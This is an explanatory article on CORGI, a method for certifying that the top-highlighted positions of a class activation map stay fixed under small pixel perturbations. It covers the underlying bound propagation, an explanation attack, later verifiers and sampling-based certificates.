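# CORGI, a method by Luca Daniel and colleagues for certifying class activation maps

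## Class activation maps, small perturbations and certificates

CORGI (Certifiably prOvable Robustness Guarantees for Interpretability mapping) is an algorithm that certifies the stability of a heatmap explaining an image classifier's decision. Given an image and a small convolutional neural network, it computes a number r and proves that the k most highlighted positions of the heatmap stay the same if no pixel value changes by more than r.

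*Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (Gu, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes CORGI. Alex Gu and Luca Daniel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote the paper with Tsui-Wei Weng, Pin-Yu Chen and Sijia Liu of IBM Research and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. They first presented the method in a contributed talk at a NeurIPS 2020 workshop on machine learning for autonomous driving, and posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in January 2023. The posted text is almost the same as the workshop version, so its comparisons with other work date from 2020. Gu and colleagues also chose their test images with driving in mind. A car's vision system has to tell similar road signs apart, and they wanted an explanation that picks out what is specific to each sign, such as the white bar of a "no entry" sign.

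### The class activation map

The heatmap in question is the class activation map (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced. It shows how much each location in a network's last convolutional layer adds to the score of a class. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. Write f_k(x,y) for the output of filter k in the last such layer at grid location (x,y), and w_k for the weight that connects filter k to the class. The map is then

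M(x,y) = Σ_k w_k f_k(x,y).

A filter with a negative weight counts as evidence against the class and lowers the map wherever it responds.

This formula only makes sense for networks with a particular ending. After the last convolutional layer comes global average pooling, which replaces each filter's grid by a single number, its average. One fully connected layer follows, and it computes the class score as a weighted sum of those averages. (A softmax function afterwards turns the scores into probabilities.) Both steps consist of additions and multiplications by constants, so the order of summation does not matter:

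S = Σ_k w_k Σ_{x,y} f_k(x,y) = Σ_{x,y} Σ_k w_k f_k(x,y) = Σ_{x,y} M(x,y).

Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a plain sum and set the bias, a constant that the last layer adds, to zero, so the map values add up to the class score. In a network that averages over an s × s grid and has a bias b, the score is the sum of the map divided by s², plus b. Neither the division nor the bias changes which positions rank highest. The relation would not hold if the network had a second fully connected layer with a nonlinear function between the two, because the score would no longer be a fixed weighted sum of the filter averages. If a fully connected layer acted directly on the grids, without pooling, each location would have its own weights, so a filter would have no single weight w_k.

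To get such an ending, Zhou and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers of three well-known networks with pooling and a single layer. In most cases this lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points, but the maps located objects quite well. On a standard benchmark, the best network, trained without bounding boxes, had a localisation error of 37.1%, against 34.2% for an older network trained with them. The map also depends on the class. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" the flat lower part. CORGI works with the map for the class the network predicts.

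The network that Gu and colleagues trained takes images of 48 × 48 pixels, and its last convolutional layer has 16 filters on a 24 × 24 grid. The map therefore has 576 cells, called map positions below, each of which depends on a whole patch of the image rather than a single pixel. The top-k set consists of the k map positions with the highest values, regardless of their order.

### Changing an explanation and keeping the class

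An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually too small for a person to notice, chosen to spoil a network's output. CORGI measures a perturbation by its ℓ∞ size, which is the largest change it makes to any pixel value. A perturbation of size δ can change every value by up to δ at once, and a colour image of 48 × 48 pixels has 6,912 values.

Most research on such perturbations concerned the predicted class. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) attacked the explanation instead in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, published at the AAAI conference in 2019. They used 512 correctly classified photographs and three methods that score the importance of each input pixel (simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT). Their perturbations moved the highlighted region to quite different parts of the picture, in one case from a truck to the cloud above it, without changing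 any image's label. Even when they just shifted each pixel value up or down by 8 at random, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed among the top 1,000 on average.

Ghorbani and colleagues note that a gradient map may correctly describe the network's sensitivity at both the original and the perturbed input, in which case the fragility lies in the network. They also found, using 1,000 small images, that the direction in which the explanation changes fastest can be at right angles to the direction in which the class score changes fastest.

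They did not test class activation maps, which use no gradients, but the CAM formula allows the same effect. The class score is the sum of the map's values, while the top-k set depends on their ranking. A perturbation that lowers the value at one position and raises it by the same amount at another can reorder the map without changing the score.

Gu and colleagues adapted one of the attacks in the fragility paper, the top-k attack, to class activation maps. For an image x and a permitted size ε it runs as follows:

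1. Compute the map of x and record B, its top-k set.
2. Starting from x, find for every pixel value the direction in which a small change would lower the sum of the map values at the positions in B.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step in that direction. Where a value has strayed more than ε from the original, pull it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, in their experiments 300 times with a step of ε/10.
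5. Of all the images produced on the way, return the one whose top-k set has the fewest positions in common with B.

The last step differs from the original attack, which returns the image with the lowest sum. The change is sensible, since the sum can fall without any position leaving the top-k set. Two other differences could matter more. Ghorbani and colleagues accept only images that keep the original prediction. The version in the CORGI paper has no such condition, so a successful perturbation may also have changed the class. Ghorbani and colleagues also divide the importance scores by their total, so an attack has to shift importance from some pixels to others. Gu and colleagues do not normalise the map this way, so their attack can lower the sum partly by reducing values across the whole map, which leaves the ranking intact.

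The networks use the ReLU function, max(y, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For the attack in step 2, the authors replace ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve close to it. They point out that the attack therefore targets the map of the softplus network rather than the original ReLU network.

### Certified, critical and attack radius

For each image there is a smallest perturbation size at which the top-k set can change. This is the critical radius r*, and it is usually unknown. An attack that succeeds at size ε exhibits an actual image with a different top-k set, so r* can be no larger than ε. A certificate works from the other side. It is a proof that no perturbation of size r or less, by whatever method anyone might find it, changes the top-k set. Hence

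r ≤ r* ≤ ε,

with r the certified radius and ε the attack radius. For one "no entry" sign and k = 15, for example, CORGI certified a radius of 0.0009, and at 0.002 the attack had displaced one of the 15 positions.

If an attack fails at some perturbation size, a better attack might still succeed, and if no certificate can be obtained at some size, the top-k set may still be stable there. The upper bound also assumes that the certificate and the attack apply to the same network. An ε found on the softplus network limits the ReLU network's r* only if the perturbed image also changes the ReLU network's map, and the algorithm as printed does not check this.

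The same three radii exist for the predicted class, and researchers have occasionally been able to compute the exact one. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) did so for a network that classifies handwritten digits and has two layers of 20 units each. On average, the certified radius was 0.0371, the exact radius 0.0830 and the attack radius 0.0871. The attack radius was within 5% of the exact one, while the certified radius was less than half of it, so nearly all of the gap between the two bounds came from the certificate. The gap may divide differently in other networks, but this result is a reason not to assume that r* lies midway between the bounds.

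Exact computation is impractical for larger networks because each ReLU is either on or off. If k of them could be in either state under the permitted perturbations, there may be up to 2ᵏ combinations to examine. Deciding whether a ReLU network's prediction is stable is NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm is known and most computer scientists believe none exists. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that even approximation is hard. If perturbations are measured by the sum of all pixel changes, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the exact radius, where n is the number of units, unless P = NP. The paper mentions an exact method that took a few hours for a single input to a network with 300 hidden units, whereas the small network in the CORGI paper has 55,296 ReLUs.

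CORGI belongs to a series of papers on lower bounds that Daniel and Weng wrote with changing co-authors. The first, *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* by Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), introduced a robustness score called CLEVER. CLEVER divides the predicted class's lead over a rival by the steepest rate at which that lead can shrink near the image, and it estimates this rate from a sample of gradients. It works on large networks, but the score is too high if the sample misses the steepest point, so it can't serve as a certificate. Fast-Lin, from the same paper as the hardness result, replaces the estimate with a proven bound for fully connected ReLU networks. CROWN, which Zhang, Weng, Chen, Hsieh and Daniel presented in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), extends the technique to functions other than ReLU, and CNN-Cert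 extends it to convolutional networks. Four of CNN-Cert's five authors also wrote CORGI. In November 2018 Daniel spoke on this work at an MIT symposium. The programme, MIT Quest for Intelligence's *Robust, Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2018), lists his talk as "Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks". His colleague Aleksander Madry, in MIT News' *3Q*, described Daniel's project as "a way to measure the resilience of a deep learning system". Madry added that users need to be able to measure the reliability of each single output, which a certificate does for one image at a time.

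### How CNN-Cert bounds a network

CNN-Cert supplies the bounds on which CORGI rests. Its basic move is to replace each ReLU, which has a kink, by two straight lines, one that never rises above it and one that never falls below it. Suppose that under all perturbations of size δ the number y entering a ReLU stays between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU passes y on unchanged, and if u is at most 0, its output is always 0. Neither case needs an approximation. When l is negative and u positive, Weng and colleagues use two parallel lines:

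u/(u − l) · y ≤ max(y, 0) ≤ u/(u − l) · (y − l).

Take l = −1 and u = 3. The slope is 3/4, the lower line is 0.75y and the upper line 0.75y + 0.75.

| y | Lower line | ReLU | Upper line |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 3 | 3 |

The next layer computes a weighted sum of the ReLU outputs. An upper bound on this sum uses the upper line where the weight is positive and the lower line where it is negative, because a negative weight reverses the inequality. The lower bound uses the opposite choice. Both bounds are linear in y, which is itself a weighted sum of the ReLU outputs one layer down, so the same substitution can be repeated back to the pixels.

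The lines give tighter bounds than the simpler method of passing forward only the ReLU output's range, 0 to 3, because they keep track of how the output depends on y. Suppose two units receive the same y and the next layer subtracts one output from the other. The true result is always 0. Using only the ranges, we get bounds of −3 and 3. With the lines, the terms in y cancel and the bounds are −0.75 and 0.75.

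The substitution gives Boopathy and colleagues two linear functions of the image that bound each output of the network from below and above. The extreme values of a linear function are easy to find. If its coefficients are a_i and every pixel value may change by up to δ, it can rise by at most δ·Σ|a_i| above its value at the original image. The same procedure, applied to the part of the network before the ReLUs, gives their ranges l and u. CNN-Cert can also use lines of different slopes, and it has similar linear bounds for max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. CORGI's network contains one max-pooling operation. CNN-Cert ran up to 17 times faster than Fast-Lin because it keeps the convolutions as convolutions.

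These bounds get worse faster than the perturbation grows. In the example, y might be 1 for the original image and move by up to 2, so it ranges from −1 to 3 and the vertical distance between the lines is 0.75. Doubling δ widens the range to −3 to 5 and increases the distance to 1.875. Halving δ keeps y between 0 and 2, where the ReLU is a straight line and the distance is zero. CNN-Cert therefore can't solve directly for the largest δ it can certify, and finds it by binary search.

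Slack also accumulates from layer to layer. For digit classifiers with four layers and 5 filters per layer, the attack radius was about three times the certified radius. With eight layers and 20 filters per layer, it was almost twelve times as large. For a seven-layer network on small photographs, it was more than a thousand times as large, and the computation took an hour and a half per image. Pooling also reduced the certified radius, which for a standard digit network was 0.0120 with pooling layers and 0.0273 without them. All these figures concern the predicted class. CORGI builds its guarantee for the map from the bounds at the last convolutional layer, before the network pools the grids into a score.

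## How CORGI proves that the highlighted positions cannot change

For a chosen perturbation size δ, CORGI uses CNN-Cert to compute a lower and an upper bound on each filter's value at each map position. These bounds hold for every image within δ of the original. The traffic-sign network has 9,216 such pairs, 16 for each of the 576 positions. CORGI converts them into bounds on the map's values, then compares the bounds for positions inside the top-k set with those for positions outside it.

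### From filter bounds to map bounds

Since k is the number of highlighted positions, let j stand for the filter here. At position p, a perturbed image has the map value

M′(p) = Σ_j w_j f′_j(p).

The weights w_j are fixed, so the only uncertainty is in the filter values, each of which lies between its bounds l_j(p) and u_j(p). The map value is lowest when filters with positive weights are as low as possible and filters with negative weights as high as possible. This gives the lower bound

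L(p) = Σ_{w_j>0} w_j l_j(p) + Σ_{w_j<0} w_j u_j(p),

and the opposite choice gives the upper bound

U(p) = Σ_{w_j>0} w_j u_j(p) + Σ_{w_j<0} w_j l_j(p).

The bounds use the weights of the class that the network predicts for the original image. If a perturbation changes the prediction, the map for the new class uses different weights, so the bounds do not apply to it. Gu and colleagues therefore suggest also computing a certified radius for the predicted class and taking the smaller of the two radii.

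### The certificate

Let B be the top-k set of the original image. Theorem 3.2 in the CORGI paper states that if

min L(p) over all p in B ≥ max U(q) over all q outside B,

then no perturbation of size δ or less changes the top-k set. The proof is one chain of inequalities. For any permitted perturbation, any position p in B and any position q outside it,

M′(p) ≥ L(p) ≥ min L ≥ max U ≥ U(q) ≥ M′(q).

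No position outside B can have a higher value than one inside it, so the k highest positions are still those in B. If the two middle terms are equal, an outside position might tie with an inside one. Under the theorem, a tie counts as no change, though a strict inequality would exclude ties.

This example uses a map with four positions and two filters, with k = 2. For simplicity, it assumes that a perturbation of size δ can move each filter value by at most 100δ. A map value can then move by at most 2 · 100δ + 1 · 100δ = 300δ. The last two columns give the bounds for δ = 0.005.

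| Position | Filter 1 (weight 2) | Filter 2 (weight −1) | Map value | L | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

The top-2 set consists of positions 1 and 2. The lowest L inside it is 4.5 and the highest U outside it is 3.5, so the test passes. At δ = 0.01 these values are 3 and 5, so the test fails. In general, the test requires 6 − 300δ ≥ 2 + 300δ, which holds up to δ = 4/600, or about 0.0067.

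The 4 in this fraction is the CAM gap, the difference between the k-th and the (k+1)-th highest map values. If every map value can move by at most cδ, the certified radius is the gap divided by 2c. In a real network the bounds widen faster than δ grows, and at different rates, so the position with the lowest L need not be the one ranked k-th. A large gap still helps, because the bounds must widen more before they meet.

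### Allowing a position to drop a few ranks

When the k-th and (k+1)-th values are nearly equal, a tiny perturbation can swap their order, although the heatmap would look much the same. For such cases, Theorem 3.3 certifies the weaker property that the original top k positions all stay within the top k₂, where k₂ is at least k.

The test again uses the lowest L inside the top-k set, but compares it with the (k₂ − k + 1)-th highest U among the outside positions instead of the highest. If the test passes, at most k₂ − k outside positions have an upper bound above the lowest L, and only those can overtake an original top-k position. Every original top-k position therefore still ranks k₂-th or better.

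In the example, setting k₂ = 3 allows one outside position to overtake, so the test ignores position 3, the outside position with the highest U, and uses position 4. The condition becomes 6 − 300δ ≥ 0 + 300δ, which raises the certified radius from about 0.0067 to 0.01. For perturbations between these two sizes, the bounds rule out position 4 overtaking position 2, but they do not rule out position 3 doing so.

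### The binary search and its misprint

Both theorems only check a given δ. CORGI finds a large δ that passes by binary search, which should run as follows:

1. Set the lower end of the search interval to 0 and the upper end to 1.
2. Run CNN-Cert with δ at the midpoint, compute L and U, and apply the test.
3. If the test passes, move the lower end to the midpoint. If it fails, move the upper end there.
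4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times and return the lower end.

In the four-position example, the first seven tests fail, at values of δ from 0.5 down to 0.0078, and the eighth passes at 0.0039. After 14 tests, the lower end has reached 0.00665, just below the true threshold. Every test needs a new run of CNN-Cert because the bounds depend on δ.

Algorithm 2, as printed in the paper, has the two updates in step 3 swapped, and it returns the upper end. If the true threshold is below 0.5, the first test fails, the lower end moves up to 0.5, and every later test fails too. The upper end never moves, so the algorithm returns 1, which is 150 times the correct radius in the example. If the threshold is 0.5 or more, every test passes and the result shrinks towards 0.

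The sentences leading up to the algorithm contain related errors. A pass at δ implies a pass at every smaller size, not every larger size as printed, and the search is for the largest certifiable radius, not the smallest. The 2020 workshop version by Gu and colleagues has the same errors. They are very unlikely to have run the algorithm in this form, since it would have returned 1 for the "no entry" sign and they report 0.0009. The errors don't affect the theorems, but anyone implementing CORGI from the printed version would get false certificates.

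L and U at a given δ hold for every image within δ of the original. If the test passes at δ, Theorem 3.2 therefore covers all smaller perturbations too, even if the test would fail at one of the smaller sizes. The corrected search returns either a δ that passed or 0, and both are certified. Gu and colleagues justify the search by stating that CNN-Cert's bounds are monotonic, meaning they can only get looser as δ grows, but the result is valid without this property.

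Monotonicity matters only for finding the largest δ that passes, and it can fail with the parallel lines described above. One example is the output max(t + 1, 0) − 0.75t, where t is a single input, originally 0. If t may move by 1.5 in either direction, the ReLU's input ranges from −0.5 to 2.5, so the lower line has slope 5/6 and the lower bound on the output is about 0.708. If t may move by 2, the slope is 3/4, the terms in t cancel, and the lower bound rises to 0.75, which is the true minimum in both cases. A test could therefore fail at one δ and pass at a larger one, and the search might return a smaller δ than the largest that passes.

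### Why the test is cautious

Some of the slack comes from the straight lines that CNN-Cert substitutes for the ReLUs. CORGI adds more when it reduces each filter to a separate pair of numbers. The bound L(2) in the example combines the lowest value of filter 1 with the highest value of filter 2, and there may be no image that produces both. Both filters process the same patch of the image. If their outputs always rose and fell by the same amount, a change of 100δ in each would change the map value by 2 · 100δ − 100δ = 100δ instead of 300δ, and the top-2 set would be safe up to δ = 0.02.

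The comparison between positions loses information in the same way. The test allows for position 2 falling to its lowest value while position 3 rises to its highest. But neighbouring positions depend on overlapping patches, and many changes, such as a slight brightening of the whole picture, tend to move them in the same direction. If perturbations shifted each filter by the same amount at all four positions, every map value would change equally and the ranking would never change. CORGI would still certify only perturbations up to 0.0067, because U(3) would exceed L(2) beyond that size.

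One remedy is to bound the difference M′(p) − M′(q) directly. Like the map value itself, this difference is a weighted sum of the last layer's filter values, so the linear bounds could be carried through it back to the pixels, and what the two positions have in common would partly cancel. But this would require more bounds. With k = 15, pairing each of the 15 positions inside the set with each of the 561 outside gives 8,415 differences.

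### A certificate from the steepest slope

Theorem 8.3, in the appendix of the CORGI paper, does work with differences. It uses local Lipschitz constants. The local Lipschitz constant of a function is the steepest rate at which it can change anywhere in a given region, here the set of images within δ of the original. For an inside position p and an outside position q, let g(p,q) = M(p) − M(q) be the lead of p over q in the original map, and let Λ(p,q) be the Lipschitz constant of that lead. A perturbation of size ε within the region can reduce the lead by at most Λ(p,q) · ε, so q can't overtake p as long as ε is at most g(p,q)/Λ(p,q). The certified radius is the smallest of these ratios over all pairs:

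r = min g(p,q)/Λ(p,q).

The CLEVER score uses the same ratio for a class's lead over other classes, but the theorem requires a proven upper bound on Λ instead of an estimate.

The theorem requires r to be no larger than δ, because the constants are valid only inside the region. If the smallest ratio is larger than δ, CORGI certifies only δ. A larger region doesn't necessarily help, because its steepest slope may be greater, which would make the ratios smaller.

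Suppose that in the four-position example the difference between two positions in the same filter changes by at most 100δ. The lead of one map value over another then changes by at most 300δ, so the certified radius is 4/300, or about 0.013, twice what Theorem 3.2 gives. If nothing is known about how positions change together, the bound is 600δ and the radius is 0.0067, the same as from Theorem 3.2. The method also has a weakness, which is that it applies the steepest slope found anywhere in the region to the whole distance from the original image.

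Gu and colleagues expected this certificate to outperform CORGI if tight estimates of the Lipschitz constants were available. They did not test it, because the estimation methods of the time were either very loose or very slow. Exact computation was possible only for networks with up to tens of units.

That obstacle has since become smaller. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, bound the same kind of constant that Theorem 8.3 requires, with perturbations measured in the ℓ∞ norm. For a single output, this constant is the maximum over the region of the sum of the absolute derivatives with respect to all pixels. The derivative of a ReLU is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, and the chain rule multiplies these zeros and ones with the network's weights. Shi and colleagues write this multiplication as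 a second network attached to the first and put linear bounds on it, much as CNN-Cert does for the original network. An earlier method, RecurJac, used plain intervals for the ReLUs that could be either on or off in the region, and got looser results. The new method came close to the exact constants on tiny networks and ran on practical convolutional networks that previous methods could not handle.

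It appeared three months before Gu and colleagues posted their paper on arXiv, with the theorem still untested. Applying it would require adding a fixed layer that computes the 8,415 differences. This looks feasible for a network of CORGI's size because the method treats each output separately and can process them in batches. It would take experiments to find out whether the radii would be larger than CORGI's.

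Exact constants are still impractical to compute for larger networks. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes their computation as NP-complete, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still lists exact methods as limited to small networks. Upper bounds have continued to improve. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) split the problem into one small optimisation per layer, so that the computation grows only linearly with depth, and their method can bound selected outputs. It does not fit Theorem 8.3 directly, because it covers plain feedforward networks and measures a perturbation by its ℓ2 size, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. For 6,912 pixel values, a perturbation of ℓ∞ size δ can have an ℓ2 size of about 83δ, so converting the constants could make them about 83 times larger.

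### Faster and tighter verifiers

Gu and colleagues wrote that CORGI's main bottleneck was the lack of fast and tight bounds for large convolutional networks. The leading tool for such bounds is now α,β-CROWN, a verifier that builds on the CROWN method of Zhang, Weng, Daniel and colleagues. It still replaces ReLUs with straight lines. Any line αy with α between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU, so instead of fixing these slopes in advance, the program adjusts them to make the final bound as tight as it can.

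If the bound is still too loose, α,β-CROWN divides the problem. It picks a ReLU that could be on or off and treats the two cases separately, because that ReLU then needs no approximation. It computes new bounds for both cases and divides again only those whose bounds are still too loose. This procedure, called branch and bound, can in principle settle every question about a ReLU network, but the number of cases may grow exponentially.

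An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared such tools since 2020. Each task gives the tool a network, a property such as "no perturbation of this size changes the class", and a time limit. The tool must prove the property or produce a counterexample. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools are converging on the same method, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN won that year and again in 2026, when it scored 2344.0 and Vibecheck came a close second with 2278.6, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

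The 2026 results give an idea of the scale that verification has reached. α,β-CROWN solved all 186 tasks on a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 units each, within a limit of about two minutes per task. The original verification times for these tasks ranged from seconds to days. Its results on four image benchmarks were more mixed:

| Benchmark | Network | Tasks | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
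|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs of 64 × 64 pixels) | 3.6 million parameters | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 (full-size photographs) | 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| German traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, binarised | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Each task in the first two benchmarks had a time limit of 100 seconds. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that uses CROWN with adjustable slopes but no branching, proved none of these 400 properties. Its bounds are closer than any other entry's to the kind that CORGI uses. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of branching, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both benchmarks, had removed tasks that plain CROWN could prove.

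The VGG-16 result is less impressive than it looks because some of its tasks allow changes to only a single pixel, though others allow changes to all 150,528 pixel values. The traffic-sign networks were trained on the same German sign dataset as CORGI's network, but they are a different kind of network, with weights and intermediate values mostly restricted to +1 and −1. The perturbation sizes run from 1 to 15, evidently on a scale of 0 to 255. The many refutations mean that these networks are unstable at those sizes, so even a better verifier could not have certified them.

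Training also affects these figures. The developers of the CIFAR-100 networks used CROWN bounds during training, which makes a network easier to verify, whereas the CORGI paper describes no such step. Even networks trained for certification can be hard to verify. In tests that Ladner and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 tasks across six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per task. On one of the networks, it timed out on 14% of tasks.

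A verifier of this type could run CORGI's test. The class activation map would be the network's output, and a counterexample would be an image on which at least one outside position exceeds an inside one. The competition's standard format allows "at least one" conditions like this. However, none of the benchmarks described in the 2026 report concerns a heatmap, and the task would be larger than usual. Proving that the predicted class is stable among 43 types of traffic sign requires 42 comparisons, while proving that a top-15 set on CORGI's map is stable requires 8,415. The verifier would also have to repeat the work for each δ that the binary search tries.

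## How tight the certificates are, and how sampling-based ones compare

Gu and colleagues tested CORGI in 2020 on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a collection of more than 50,000 colour images in 43 classes. Their network has four convolutional layers with 8, 8, 16 and 16 filters and classifies about 92% of the test images correctly. They drew 100 random images from each of two classes, "priority road" and "no entry". For each image they computed the certified radius r and then searched for the smallest size ε at which their attack changed the top-k set.

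### The gap between certificate and attack

The median ratio ε/r was 4.7 for the priority-road signs and 5.0 for the no-entry signs. (Gu and colleagues write that CORGI's bounds are 4–5 times "larger" than the attack's, but this should be "smaller".) The plots leave out 9 of the 200 images, one priority-road sign and eight no-entry signs, with ratios of 20 or more. Gu and colleagues describe these as outliers with abnormally large attack radii. The ratio alone does not show whether the attack did badly on these images or the certificate is very loose there. It is unclear whether the medians include them, but adding eight large values to the no-entry sample would move its median up by only four places in the ranking, so 5.0 is probably not far off.

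A ratio of 5 means that r* could be anywhere between r and 5r. A stronger attack would shrink the ratio even if CORGI stayed the same, and Gu and colleagues tried only one attack. They found that running it for more steps made little difference, but a different attack might do better. The upper end of the range is also less certain than the lower end, because they ran the attack on a softplus copy of the network.

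The appendix adds 100 images from each of five further classes, with a similar spread of ratios. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that CORGI performs fairly uniformly across the test data. That seems reasonable for this network, although 36 of the 43 classes remain untested. The results are weak evidence about larger networks, on which CNN-Cert's bounds are looser.

Gu and colleagues also observed that CORGI's radius was almost always smaller than the certified radius for the predicted class, though they give no figures. For most images, CORGI's radius therefore certifies both the class and the top-k set.

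### How small the certified changes are

The ratios don't measure the absolute size of the radii. For the sample "no entry" sign, r was 0.0009. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as CORGI's search range suggests, that is about a quarter of one grey level in an 8-bit image (1/255, or about 0.0039). Any other 8-bit image differs from the original by at least one full level in some pixel, so the certificate doesn't cover it. The certificate covers only finer differences, such as those from resizing an image before it reaches the network.

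A better certificate would not help much here. The attack already succeeded at ε = 0.002, half a grey level. If that result carries over to the ReLU network, r* is at most 0.002, and even a perfect certificate would be below one grey level. The ratio for this sign is at most 2.2, well under the median for its class, so the certificate is small mainly because the map itself is unstable. At ε = 0.07, about 18 grey levels, only 3 of the top 15 positions remained.

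The relaxed certificate, which lets the original top k positions drop as far as rank k₂, gives larger radii. For one image and a fixed k, raising k₂ slightly above k increased the certified radius considerably, but further increases added less and less. The paper's explanation breaks off mid-sentence. One likely reason is that CNN-Cert's bounds widen faster than the perturbation grows, so each further increase in the gap between map values adds less to the radius.

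Choosing k well can also give a larger radius. When Gu and colleagues varied k from 1 to 50, both the certified and the attack radii rose with the CAM gap. They suggest using the gap to choose k, since a small k may miss relevant regions and a large one may include noise. But a large gap shows only that the top-k set is hard to change, and it could occur at a k that leaves out half of the sign.

CORGI takes about a minute per image even on this small network, which is fast enough to audit a few hundred images in advance but too slow to check explanations while a car is driving. Cars also use larger networks and much larger camera images. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that CORGI does not yet scale to such uses.

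### Certificates from random noise

Sampling-based certificates treat the network as a black box instead of carrying bounds through its layers. They use randomised smoothing, which runs the network on many copies of the image with random noise added and averages the results. A small change to the image has a limited effect on the average, because the noisy copies of the original and changed images overlap heavily.

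Let p be the probability that a pixel ranks among the most important ones when the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the image changes by an ℓ2 distance of at most ρ, this probability is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ρ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Nothing in the formula depends on the network, so it applies to networks of any size.

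*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) used this result to certify explanations a year before CORGI. It started from SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image, and proved a lower bound on how many of the top K entries stay in the top K. For example, at least four of the top five stay if none of the first four can fall behind the sixth or any lower entry. If fewer than four stayed, at least one of the first four would have dropped out, and an entry from sixth place or lower would have overtaken it.

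With 50 samples, the number SmoothGrad's inventors suggested, this proof requires a gap of at least 0.79 between entries on a scale from 0 to 1, just to allow for sampling error. Levine and colleagues reduced the required gap to about 0.06 by using 8,192 samples, but the bounds were still nearly worthless. They then set the largest entries of each noisy map to 1 and all others to 0 before averaging. This version gave useful bounds for ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.03 on 64 photographs from ImageNet, a standard large image collection, with a 50-layer network.

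Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, tried to extend such guarantees to ℓ∞ perturbations. One of the authors is Sijia Liu, who also worked on CORGI. Their method gives each pixel a score according to its rank in each noisy map and averages the scores. The proof uses the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a large network and ordinary photographs, the theory promised the following overlap between the top-k sets before and after an attack:

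| ℓ∞ size of the attack | Overlap promised | Overlap measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| 0.03 | 50.8% | 65.6% |
| 0.04 | 27.1% | 62.8% |

These sizes are more than 20 times CORGI's radius for the sample sign, but there is reason to doubt the guarantee. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that smoothing with independent noise on each input value can certify an ℓ∞ radius of at most the order of 1/√d for a predicted class, where d is the number of input values. This limit also applies to the generalised Gaussian noise that Liu and colleagues use.

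Their proof appears to avoid this limit by omitting a factor of n, the number of input values. It computes the divergence from shifting a single value. When the noise is independent, the divergences add up, so shifting all n values by the same amount makes the total n times as large. The measured overlaps are still valid, but they come from an attack on the plain gradient map, and an attack on the smoothed map might have reduced the overlap further.

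### Twelve kinds of map on ImageNet networks

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.15 to the image 100 times and compute a map for each copy.
2. In each map, label the top K% of pixels "important" and the rest "not important".
3. For each pixel, test whether one of the two labels has a probability above 0.75.
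4. If so, certify that label. Otherwise abstain.

The certified ℓ2 radius, from the formula above, is σ·Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.15 × 0.674, or about 0.10. The label's probability can fall to 0.5 at that distance but no lower, so the label remains the more common of the two within it. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty because the probability is estimated from 100 samples. The sample size also limits how high the threshold can be. Even if a pixel receives the same label all 100 times, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the label's probability exceeds about 0.93. When Anani and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.95, they could no longer certify any pixels.

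They applied the procedure to 12 explanation methods, including CAM, on five ImageNet classifiers. Four were convolutional networks with up to 152 layers, and the fifth was a vision transformer, on which they did not run CAM. They used 100 photographs for each experiment, chosen from those that two of the networks classified with high confidence, so the results may be better than they would be for typical images.

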